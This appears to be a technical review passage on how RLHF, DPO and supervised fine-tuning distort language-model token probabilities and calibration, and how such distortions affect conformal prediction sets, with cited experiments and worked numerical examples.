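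The KL penalty makes the solution less extreme. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51% of people prefer that answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that the KL term only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under the penalty, every answer keeps some probability if the reference model gave it any. This guarantee is weak in practice because the remaining probability can be as small as 0.004 or less.

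Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that DPO minimises a log loss for predicting which response people prefer. This loss is a proper scoring rule for preferences, but it does not ensure that the probabilities of the answers themselves are calibrated.

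DPO's loss on a single preference pair also has no finite minimum. If Δ is the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, each measured relative to the reference model, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, note that its derivative, −βσ(−βΔ), is negative for every finite Δ. Training on the pair therefore keeps widening the gap, though the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. They present this as a theorem about facts the model doesn't know, but the algebra holds for any pair. A finite optimum exists if the data contain conflicting labels for the same pair, but not if each pair has only one label.

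### Preference collapse

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, a trained model's outputs barely reflect a minority's preferences. They mainly argue that even a perfect reward model would not prevent this. The solution multiplies the preferences implied by the reward by the reference model's probabilities, so it reproduces what people prefer only if β = 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability. In the example above, β = 1 still gave the first answer a probability of 0.71, although only 62% of people preferred it. If the reference model already puts nearly all its probability on one response, the reward can hardly change that.

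In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's preference between two sampled responses was usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length cause these extremes, because a response's probability shrinks with each added token. They also propose a different penalty that would make the model match the labellers' preferences exactly. Matching preferences would still not calibrate the model for correctness, because an answer that 62% of people prefer is not necessarily right 62% of the time.

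Option letters all have the same length, so length cannot explain overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that a model trained to favour one response heavily also learns to favour one letter heavily, whether or not it is correct. They report ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20 for four models after RLHF or DPO, on a mixture of general, medical and elementary science questions. They chose those four partly for their poor calibration, so the figures don't measure how common the problem is, and they found the official Llama 3.1 8B chat model decently calibrated.

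*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) tested open models on a multilingual version of MMLU. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in every language, including languages unlikely to be in the tuning data. This gives some support to the idea of a general habit, since memorised answers could hardly produce that pattern, but it doesn't show which stage of tuning is responsible.

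### Testing the explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths only, after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). The researchers sampled 50 responses per question.

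| Model and style of response | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, concise | Calibrated | Reliably calibrated |
| Base, sentence | Calibrated | Reliably calibrated |
| Base, chain-of-thought | None | Underconfident |
| Instruct, concise | None | Often overconfident |
| Instruct, sentence | None | Often overconfident |
| Instruct, chain-of-thought | None | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

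The base models' calibration did not depend on size, and some with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. When base models reasoned first, their most common answer on GSM8K was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples, so their confidence was too low. Reward training cannot have caused this underconfidence in base models. The result fits the theory's condition that a model must be able to predict its answer in advance.

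The theory covers only the conditions under which calibration should appear, so miscalibrated instruct models are consistent with it but do not confirm it. The three Mistral 7B models from the previous section are a sharper test because they are successive versions of one model. The base model and its supervised version were both trained with log loss, and only the version that then went through DPO was badly miscalibrated. This is the pattern the theory suggests, but it comes from a single training recipe.

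To compare the methods on identical data, Xie and colleagues trained separate copies of the chat model Qwen3-4B for 1,600 steps with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO). The data covered seven tasks, including common-sense questions, news classification, maths and trivia. For tasks with fixed labels, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

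| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper's abstract describes GRPO and DPO as degrading the reliability of confidence, but both lowered the ECE slightly. The researchers attribute this to the gain in accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without lowering the model's confidence. Since Qwen3-4B had already been through GRPO, much of the harm probably occurred before the experiment. The comparison does show that log loss repaired a distorted model, while the two reward-based methods left most of the distortion in place. Supervised fine-tuning also had the advantage of training on examples from the same tasks as the test, which ordinary instruction tuning lacks.

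Huang and colleagues tested the effect of prolonged preference training by running DPO on a Mistral 7B chat model for ten passes over the data. They evaluated it on 22,267 factual questions, using the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities as confidence. The ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth. The gap between the two largest logits also grew, from 3.61 to 4.51, consistent with their argument.

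Part of that rise in ECE came from a drop in accuracy, from 47.6% to 42.9%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so confidence also rose, from about 76% after one pass to 84% after ten.

Huang and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that caps the margin. After ten passes, the logit gap was only 3.77 and accuracy was still 47.6%, but the ECE had risen to 0.363. Adding accuracy and ECE again gives an average confidence of about 84%. The cap prevented the loss of accuracy and cut the number of wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more from 2,137 to 1,480. It did not lower average confidence, so growing logit gaps cannot be the whole explanation. In Qwen3-8B, ordinary DPO produced no runaway growth in the logit gap.

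In Huang and colleagues' counts, the chat template adds far more high-confidence errors than tuning does without it, although they conclude that the changed parameters account for most of the overconfidence. On the same factual questions, a Llama 3 8B base model made 18 errors with a confidence of at least 0.95, while the chat version made 108 with a plain prompt and 637 inside its chat template. Some of their counts for the same model differ between tables, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The two causes are also hard to separate, because developers usually tune a chat model on text inside its template, and the effects of that training may be strongest there.

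### How supervised fine-tuning can do harm

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a proper loss, but Zhu and colleagues found that it usually worsened LLaMA-7B's calibration. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for Dolly-v2-7B, a Pythia base model further trained on instructions and responses. On questions about cause and effect in text, Dolly-v2-7B had an ECE of 0.36, compared with 0.13 for Pythia-7B, and its answer probabilities were more concentrated.

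A proper scoring rule favours true frequencies only on average over fresh examples from the relevant population. Instruction data may be reused during training and may not represent that population. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, describe the usual practice of computing the loss on response tokens but not prompt tokens. Their datasets include LIMA, with 1,000 carefully chosen examples used for five passes, and a cleaned version of Alpaca, with 52,000 machine-written examples used for two.

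On a second pass through the training data, the model has already seen the examples. Each prompt typically comes with one recorded response, and the model can lower its training loss by moving that response's probability towards 1. Suppose 100 training questions each have one of two answers recorded, the first for 70 questions and the second for 30. A model that cannot tell the questions apart minimises its training loss by giving the first answer a probability of 0.7. Once it has memorised which answer goes with each question, it minimises the loss by being certain of the recorded answer on all 100, and it may carry that certainty over to new questions.

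Nakkiran and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident. Developers of classifiers care about accuracy and may keep training after the loss on unseen images starts to rise, whereas developers of language models usually stop pretraining before that happens. Fine-tuning a large model repeatedly on a few thousand examples looks more like training a classifier in this way. Chatterjee and colleagues likewise suspect that giving response tokens full weight encourages the model to memorise response patterns. Full weight performed best in only 18 of their 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, though they did not measure calibration.

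Like repetition, training on questions the model can already answer can worsen calibration. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a school science dataset, by whether Llama3-8B could answer them before training. They then fine-tuned the model on six mixtures of equal size, from entirely unknown to entirely known questions. Calibration was best with only unknown questions, and even a one-fifth share of known ones made it worse.

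When the model was trained on known questions, meaning those it already got right, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps while confidence continued to rise. With unknown questions, the two rose together. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the model fits material it has already learned. A simpler explanation may be that the model's first choice is almost always correct on a training set of known questions, so near certainty is calibrated there but overconfident on a test where the model makes mistakes. Removing known questions does not reliably improve calibration. Deleting a quarter of them improved it on one science dataset but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

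The supervised training by Xie and colleagues seems to contradict this, because for maths and trivia they trained the model on its own correct answers, which are known material by definition. But they measured confidence on those tasks as the probability of "Yes" to a question about whether an answer was correct, and the training data included such questions. The labels therefore gave the model information about its own errors, which correct answers alone would not do.

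This view helps reconcile the conflicting results on supervised fine-tuning. Log loss should preserve calibration when the training examples resemble the questions the model will face and training stops before the loss on unseen examples rises. The MMLU results of Zhu and colleagues fit this view because the OpenAssistant model lost calibration only after its first pass through the training data, and the more uniform Alpaca data harmed calibration more. The supervised Mistral model may have been fine-tuned less aggressively, and calibration over meanings may be less sensitive to changes in wording than letter probabilities are.

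The theory is also compatible with the LLaMA-7B experiments, in which PPO did no further damage. The formula for π* describes the result of running reward training to its optimum, and a short run with LoRA may stop well before that. The amount of distortion in a chat model's probabilities would then depend on the size of its reward gaps, the value of β and the length of training, which developers of the most widely used models seldom publish in full.

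## Does an answer token's probability measure belief in the answer?

Instruction tuning can make an answer's probability too high, but the probability can also reflect things other than the answer. A token probability is a forecast of the next piece of text. It reflects how strongly the model's knowledge supports an answer (loosely, its belief) only if the next token determines which answer the model gives and little else affects that token. Chat models often don't meet this condition, so their probabilities may forecast the text accurately and still be a poor basis for a nonconformity score.

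### First tokens that are not answers

A chat model may start its reply to a multiple-choice question with "Sure!" or refuse to answer. Comparing only the probabilities of A, B, C and D still gives a most likely letter, but the model may go on to write a different answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens. They told six chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter and recorded the most probable letter at the first token. Then they let each model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option the model chose. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, did the same with Gemma 7B.

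| Chat model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch between Llama 2 7B's most probable first-token answer and its written answer reached 66.2%, partly because the model often refused to give an opinion. It also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, although its first-token probabilities still ranked one answer letter above the others each time.

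Some of the mismatch comes from reading probabilities at the wrong token. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:" and Llama 2 began with a space, so the answer letter came later. Using Gemma's third token and Llama 2's second made the choices slightly more robust to changes in the question, but still less robust than the written answers.

These models are old, and their mismatch rates are now only of historical interest. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports how often the most probable first token was an option letter in somewhat newer models. On MMLU the share was 85.9% for Qwen2 7B, 27.6% for Mistral Nemo, 10.7% for Phi-4 and 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. These shares don't measure mismatch, because the most probable letter may still agree with the written answer when the most probable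 token is not a letter. Llama 3.1 8B got 63.1% of the questions right on its letter probabilities alone, so those probabilities contained a good deal of information even though its most probable first token was usually not a letter.

Cappelletti and colleagues then began each reply for the model with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of valid first tokens to 99.3% and accuracy to 68.4%, and cut a variant of the ECE from 0.206 to 0.129. Some apparent overconfidence may therefore come from reading the probabilities too early. This probably doesn't explain the gap between base and chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, because they had already begun the assistant's turn with "Answer:".

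Normalising over the options hides how little probability the model gave them. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right: 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, and the five numbers together got about 5 × 10⁻¹². Dividing by that tiny total still gives an ordinary-looking distribution over the numbers. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts had an AUROC of 49%, no better than chance. Beginning the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised it to 62%.

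Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the options' first tokens before normalising. A low total is a warning, but the score can still be useful. When they asked Qwen3 models whether an answer to a trivia question was true or false, the words "True" and "False" together had a median probability below 10⁻⁷, yet comparing their probabilities gave an AUROC of 86%. The only way to tell whether such a score works is to test it on labelled questions.

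*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two ways of tokenizing the end of the prompt, one that includes the space before the answer letter in the letter's token and one that keeps it separate. Guo and colleagues cite accuracy changes of up to 11% from such differences in tokenization.

Suppose a model has a 0.90 probability of starting its reply with "Sure", and the four answer letters have probabilities of 0.06, 0.03, 0.007 and 0.003. After normalising over the letters, A has 0.60 and B has 0.30, so their LAC scores are 0.40 and 0.70, which don't reflect the high probability of "Sure". Coverage still holds, as it does with any score. But if the letters rank the options badly, as they did for Gemma 7B, the sets must be larger. A set can also leave out the answer that the user reads in the reply.

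### Near-certain openers

The first token can have a probability close to 1 for reasons that have little to do with the answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied replies to maths problems, which usually open with a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". For each problem, they listed the model's 20 most probable opening tokens, forced the model to begin with one of them, let it finish as usual and checked the final answer.

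The chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its top opener an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, and its 20th about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Its accuracy was 96.66% with the top opener and 96.63% with the 20th. The base version spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% with the top opener to 55.3% with the 20th. So an opener's probability had some connection with accuracy in the base model but almost none in the chat model.

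Other models showed a similar pattern. Across nine combinations of post-trained model and dataset, the top opener was between a thousand and ten million times as probable as the 20th, but accuracy never differed by more than 6.3 points.

Kim and No also saw the top opener's probability rise during training with GRPO. GRPO gives every token in a successful solution, including the opener, the same credit. A common opener appears in many successful solutions, so training keeps raising its probability even if another opener would have worked as well.

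The experiment did not directly test the calibration of answer letters, because it forced opening tokens rather than answers. Comparing the two versions of Gemma also does not show which stage of its training sharpened the preference. The chat model's flat accuracy may partly reflect its skill, since a model that solves nearly every problem may recover from an odd opening that would cause a weaker model to fail.

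The result matters most for a score that adds up −log p over a whole reply. An opener with a probability of 0.995 adds 0.005 to the score, while one with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷ adds about 15. A final answer with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Two replies with the same reasoning and answer could therefore fall on opposite sides of the conformal threshold because one starts with "Initially". Averaging over 200 tokens shrinks the opener's effect to 0.075, but it shrinks the answer token's effect by the same factor.

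### One answer in many wordings

Open questions add the problem that several replies can mean the same thing. In this invented example, a model answers a question about the capital of Australia, and each word counts as one token:

| Reply | Probability | −log p | −log p per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.47 |
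| Sydney | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| The capital is Sydney | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |

Replies that mean Canberra, the correct answer, have a total probability of 0.60, and those that mean Sydney have 0.32. But the most probable single reply is "Sydney", which therefore has the lowest nonconformity score. With a conformal threshold of 1.3, the prediction set would contain only "Sydney". A threshold of 2 would include four replies but only two distinct meanings, so the size of the set would overstate the model's uncertainty.

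Dividing an answer's negative log-probability by its length creates a different error. "The capital is Sydney" then scores better than "Canberra", although it is less than a tenth as probable. Predictable tokens lower the average, and "capital" and "is" are almost certain after "The".

Guo and colleagues trace the wording problem to Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who described how generic strings take probability that would otherwise go to the intended answers. According to *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, the obvious fix of adding up the probabilities of all correct wordings is intractable, because nobody can list them all.

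Instruction tuning can make this problem worse by changing how a model phrases its answers. Benchmarks often store short reference answers, while a chat model may tend to answer in full sentences. If the model gives the bare word "Canberra" a probability of 0.001, the right answer gets a score of 6.9, even if the model would almost certainly have named Canberra in a sentence. Many such calibration questions raise the threshold, which then partly reflects the difference in phrasing between the model and the benchmark. Wrong answers in the model's usual phrasing can then get into the prediction sets.

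### Answers after written reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning may determine the answer well before the answer token. If the reasoning ends with "so the second option is correct", the letter B is nearly certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The token's probability then mostly measures how reliably the model copies its conclusion.

The probability of an answer y to a question x, before the model has written any reasoning r, is

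P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) P(y | x, r)

Suppose the model's reasoning leads to B in 60% of its attempts and to C in the other 40%, and the model then gives that letter a probability of 0.99. The probability of B given the question alone is about 0.60, but the final token of a single attempt has a probability of 0.99, whether it is B or C. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) distinguishes these two quantities and tries to approximate the answer's probability given the question alone. Computing that probability exactly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible piece of reasoning.

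Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven chat models the MMLU questions twice, asking once for the letter alone and once for at least three steps of reasoning first. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.28. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had slightly lower ECEs with reasoning, but they also made fewer mistakes. On the questions where a model chose the same letter both times, so that its accuracy could not change, reasoning increased the ECE of all seven models.

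More direct evidence of copying comes from models that answer questions about images. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) took 3,900 responses in which Qwen3-VL 8B's reasoning contained its final answer. They blanked out every mention of that answer in the reasoning and recomputed the final answer's probability. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking of right and wrong answers and 1 for a perfect one.

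| Text before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with random words blanked out | 0.210 |
| Reasoning with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |

Removing the answer's name restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality, strong evidence that explicit mentions of the answer caused most of the damage in this experiment. The result is harder to interpret for visual maths problems, where blanking out random words also did harm, perhaps by disrupting the calculation.

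The problem also affects models trained to reason. Welch and colleagues compared the ordinary chat model with its reasoning-trained version on the same kind of maths problem. The reasoning-trained version was more accurate (80.3% versus 63.6%), but its answer probability was practically random at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a prediction rejection ratio of 0.011 versus 0.432 for the chat model.

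The results for text-only reasoning models are more mixed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the thinking mode of Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. When six confidence signals were combined to predict correctness in the 8-billion-parameter model, the coefficient on the answer's log-probability was positive with thinking off and negative with thinking on. The sign did not reverse at 32 billion parameters, and each coefficient depends on the other five signals, so the result is only weak evidence that a high answer probability by itself predicts an error.

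*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found only a low correlation between the certainty of the final answer tokens and accuracy. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which covers Qwen, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss models, found some signal in the answer tokens. Their logit gap separated right from wrong responses to the same question with an AUROC of 63%. For comparisons between different questions, the reasoning or the summary that followed it more often gave the better signal. This makes answer-token scores less suited to conformal prediction, which applies one threshold to all questions.

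When the LAC score is computed after the reasoning, the option the reasoning supports scores close to 0 and every other option scores close to 1, on both easy and hard questions. The score therefore contains little information beyond which option the model chose. The coverage guarantee still holds if the reasoning is produced in the same way for calibration and test questions.

### Preferred letters

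Option letters avoid the problem of wording, but a model may favour a letter regardless of the answer it stands for. Wang and colleagues saw this in *My Answer is C* when they added a formatting example with the answer C to their survey prompts. With the example, C was Llama 2 70B's most probable first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt had no example and told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

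*Look at the Text* measures letter bias on MMLU by comparing the recall of each letter, which is the share of questions with that correct answer on which the model chooses it. Large differences between the four recalls indicate a preference. Written answers showed less bias than first tokens in every model except Mistral 7B, which usually did start with a letter. PriDe, a correction that estimates and removes a model's general preference for each letter, reduced the bias of the first tokens. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, whose first tokens disagreed with the text more than half the time, the written answers were still less biased than the corrected first tokens. Some apparent letter bias may therefore be another effect of reading the wrong token.

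However, changing the order of the options still altered written answers, and did so more than typos or swapped words did. Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding in which reordering the options cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%.

A simple example shows how letter bias affects LAC. Suppose that, without the bias, a model would give the right option a probability of 0.55 and each of the three others 0.15, and that the bias doubles the weight of option A. If the right option is at A, its normalised probability is 1.10/1.55, or 0.71, and its LAC score is 0.29. If it is at D, its probability is 0.55/1.15, or 0.48, and its score is 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction set therefore includes the right answer only when it is at A, although the question and the model's knowledge are the same in both cases.

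Average coverage still reaches its target if right answers are distributed over the letters in the same way in the calibration and test questions. Even then, questions whose right answer is A get more coverage than those whose right answer is D. If A is the right answer more often in the calibration questions than in the test questions, exchangeability fails, and coverage on the test questions can fall below the target.

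## What does a distorted score do to the conformal threshold?

Overconfidence, odd openers and a preference for one letter all distort the score, but average coverage still reaches its target if they affect calibration and test questions alike. When correct answers get worse scores, the conformal threshold rises until enough of them fall below it again. Wrong answers may then fall below it too, which makes the prediction sets larger.

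### Why average coverage holds

The proof of the coverage guarantee uses the rank of the right answer's score on a new question among the n calibration scores. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains the intuition by supposing that all n + 1 question-answer pairs are in a bag and we have forgotten which one is new. Under exchangeability, each pair is equally likely to be the new one, so if no two scores tie, the new pair's score has probability 1/(n+1) of taking each rank.

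The prediction set contains the right answer when the new score is at or below q̂, the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If its rank is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it, so q̂ is not below it. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores are below it, including q̂. The probability of coverage is therefore exactly k/(n+1). *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the same value. With 19 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, k is 18 and coverage is 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only increase coverage, because an answer whose score equals the threshold stays in the set.

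The proof doesn't depend on the size of the scores or how they relate to the model's accuracy, but it does require the score to be the same function for all n + 1 questions, chosen without looking at the calibration answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore use one part of the data to build the score and another to set the threshold. Trying ten prompts on the calibration questions and keeping the one with the smallest prediction sets breaks this condition, because the chosen prompt may suit those questions better than new ones.

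In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a language model lists possible next steps for a robot as lettered options. LAC turns the letter probabilities into a prediction set, and the robot asks a person for help whenever the set has more than one option. If the person always helps correctly, coverage guarantees a rate of completed tasks. The researchers also guarantee minimal help, but this guarantee, unlike coverage, requires the model's probabilities to be the true ones. They suggest that the model's probabilities may be a good approximation of the true ones if it was trained on large amounts of data with a proper scoring rule.

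That describes a base model better than a chat model. With an overconfident chat model, the robot would still complete its tasks at the guaranteed rate, but it might ask for help more often than it needs to.

### Distortions that change nothing

Suppose a distortion replaces every score s with g(s), where g is strictly increasing. The calibration scores keep their order, so the threshold changes from q̂ to g(q̂). A candidate stays in the set if g(s) ≤ g(q̂), which is true exactly when s ≤ q̂, so every prediction set is unchanged.

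Papers define probability scores differently. LAC uses 1 − p, *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) thresholds −log p, and *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) mentions 1/p as an option for classification. Split conformal prediction would give the same sets with all three because each score falls as p rises.

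A distortion of this kind can still ruin calibration. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of yes-or-no questions, with confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 equally common. Multiplying its logits by four raises both probabilities to the fourth power and divides them by their new sum, so the confidences become 0.835, 0.967, 0.996 and 0.9998. Accuracy doesn't change, so the ECE rises from zero to 0.20, which is typical of the worse chat models. But each new probability depends only on the old one and increases with it, so LAC returns the same sets.

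A high ECE alone is therefore not evidence that conformal prediction will work badly. The distortion harms it only if it changes the order of the scores, creates ties, or affects some kinds of question more than others.

### Sharpening can change the order across questions

With more than two options, raising probabilities to a power and renormalizing them can change the order of questions by the right answer's probability. The table applies the fourth power to two invented questions and lists the right answer's probability first.

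| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.16, 0.84 |
| Three options | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.32, 0.28 |

Before sharpening, the right answer to the two-option question has a higher probability than the right answer to the other question, but afterwards it has a much lower one. Sharpening preserves the order of answers within each question, but renormalising divides by about 0.155 for the two-option question and 0.037 for the other. An answer's new probability therefore depends on both its old probability and how the model spread the rest. If every question has only two options, the other option always has probability 1 − p, so this reversal cannot occur.

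In this example, the flip makes the prediction sets larger. Before sharpening, three options pass a cutoff of 0.35, including both right answers. After sharpening, the cutoff has to drop to about 0.16 to include both, and all five options pass.

Flips can also help. Park and colleagues give an example with probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 on one input and 3/4, 1/4, 0 on another. Softening the second distribution to nearly 1/2, 1/2, 0 raises the probability of its second label above those of all three labels on the first input. A single cutoff can then keep both plausible labels on the second input and none on the first, which was impossible before. They expect calibrated probabilities to be better ordered across inputs, but this is not mathematically guaranteed.

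These examples may overstate the problem. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) found that softening overconfident image classifiers hardly changed LAC's average set size, and *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) argues that sharpening can shrink APS sets. So if instruction tuning only multiplied all logits by a constant, the harm to LAC might be small. But preference training does more than rescale logits, because differences in reward can reorder options within and across questions.

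### Confident mistakes determine the threshold

With 19 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is also the second largest. It comes from the question on which the right answer had its second-lowest probability. In this invented example, a base model and a chat model go through the same procedure:

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
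| Two lowest probabilities of a right answer | 0.12 and 0.20 | 0.0005 and 0.002 |
| LAC threshold | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| Lowest probability that LAC keeps | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Probabilities on a new question | 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.985, 0.010, 0.004, 0.001 |
| Options in the set | 1 | 3 |

The chat model looks much more certain about the new question, but its set is three times as large because of two calibration questions. On both, it gave nearly all the probability to a wrong answer and almost none to the right one, which lowered the cutoff to 0.002. The other 17 questions don't affect the cutoff as long as their scores are lower than these two scores, even if the model answered all of them correctly.

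If the chat model had made only one mistake on the 19 questions, the second-largest score would have come from a question it got right. If the model had given the right answer to that question a probability of 0.97, the threshold would be 0.03, and the set for the new question would contain one option.

For a polarised model, very little lies between these two outcomes. The correct answer scores close to 0 when the model is right and close to 1 when it is wrong, so the threshold depends on whether mistakes are rarer or more common than the chosen error rate. If the model is wrong on exactly 10% of questions, about 58% of random calibration sets of 19 contain two or more mistakes and give a threshold near 1. The other 42% give a threshold near 0. Coverage averaged over calibration sets is 90%, as guaranteed, but one user gets sets of several options and another gets at most one option per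 question, only because they labelled different questions. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation unless the model's error rate is very close to the target.

When a model is wrong more often than the target allows, some of the coverage has to come from options it did not rank first. In the comparison on MMLU exam questions by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the Gemma 3 4B chat model was wrong on 41.9% of questions, so sets containing only its top answer would cover 58.1%. To reach 90%, the sets must also include the right answer on at least three quarters of the questions it got wrong. This is true of any score built on that model's probabilities. The number of wrong options included along with the right ones can vary, and it depends on the order of the very small probabilities.

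### Ties and missing probabilities

Rounding can destroy this order. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so 1 − p rounds to exactly 1 for any p below about 0.00024. Two rejected options with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001 then get the same LAC score, although the first is ten times as probable. Their negative logarithms, 9.2 and 11.5, remain distinct. The two formulas give identical sets in exact arithmetic, but computing the logarithm directly from the logits is safer for a saturated model (one whose probabilities are very close to 0 or 1).

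If many scores tie at the threshold, all options with that score enter the prediction set. For example, a fully saturated model gives its chosen option a probability of 1 and the other three 0. Suppose the target is 90% coverage. If the model is right on 80% of questions, the threshold is 1 and every set contains all four options. If it is right on 92%, the threshold is 0 and every set contains only the chosen option.

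Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a user can break ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores. In the 80% case, each rejected option then enters the set with a probability of one half. Coverage falls from 100% to the intended 90%, and the average set shrinks from 4 options to 2.5. That is better, but the rejected options are included at random, so the noise can't restore an order that rounding has removed.

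Closed models have a similar problem because their interfaces may return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical questions, computes its conformal scores for GPT models from such a list. An option letter missing from the list has no score, so the researcher must assign one. Treating its probability as zero is valid if the same rule applies to the calibration questions, but all missing letters then tie at a score of 1. If the right letter is missing on more than about 10% of calibration questions, the threshold is 1 and every set contains all the options.

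Dropping the calibration questions on which the right letter is missing would make the threshold too low, because the model does worst on those questions and new ones like them will still turn up. The same problem can arise with open questions, when none of the answers sampled from the model is right. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) keeps such questions and gives them an infinite score.

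### Which ranking matters

The AUROC of a model's top answers takes no account of the options it rejected. Conformal prediction needs right answers to rank above wrong options across all questions. Each set contains the right answer or doesn't, plus some number of wrong options, so

average set size = coverage + average number of wrong options per set

With four options and 90% coverage, the average set size is 0.9 + 3f, where f is the share of wrong options, pooled over questions, that score at or below the threshold. A random score includes wrong options as often as right ones, so f is 0.9 and the average set has 3.6 options. A perfect score would give f = 0. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, attributing validity to the conformal procedure and efficiency to how well the score ranks acceptable answers above unacceptable ones.

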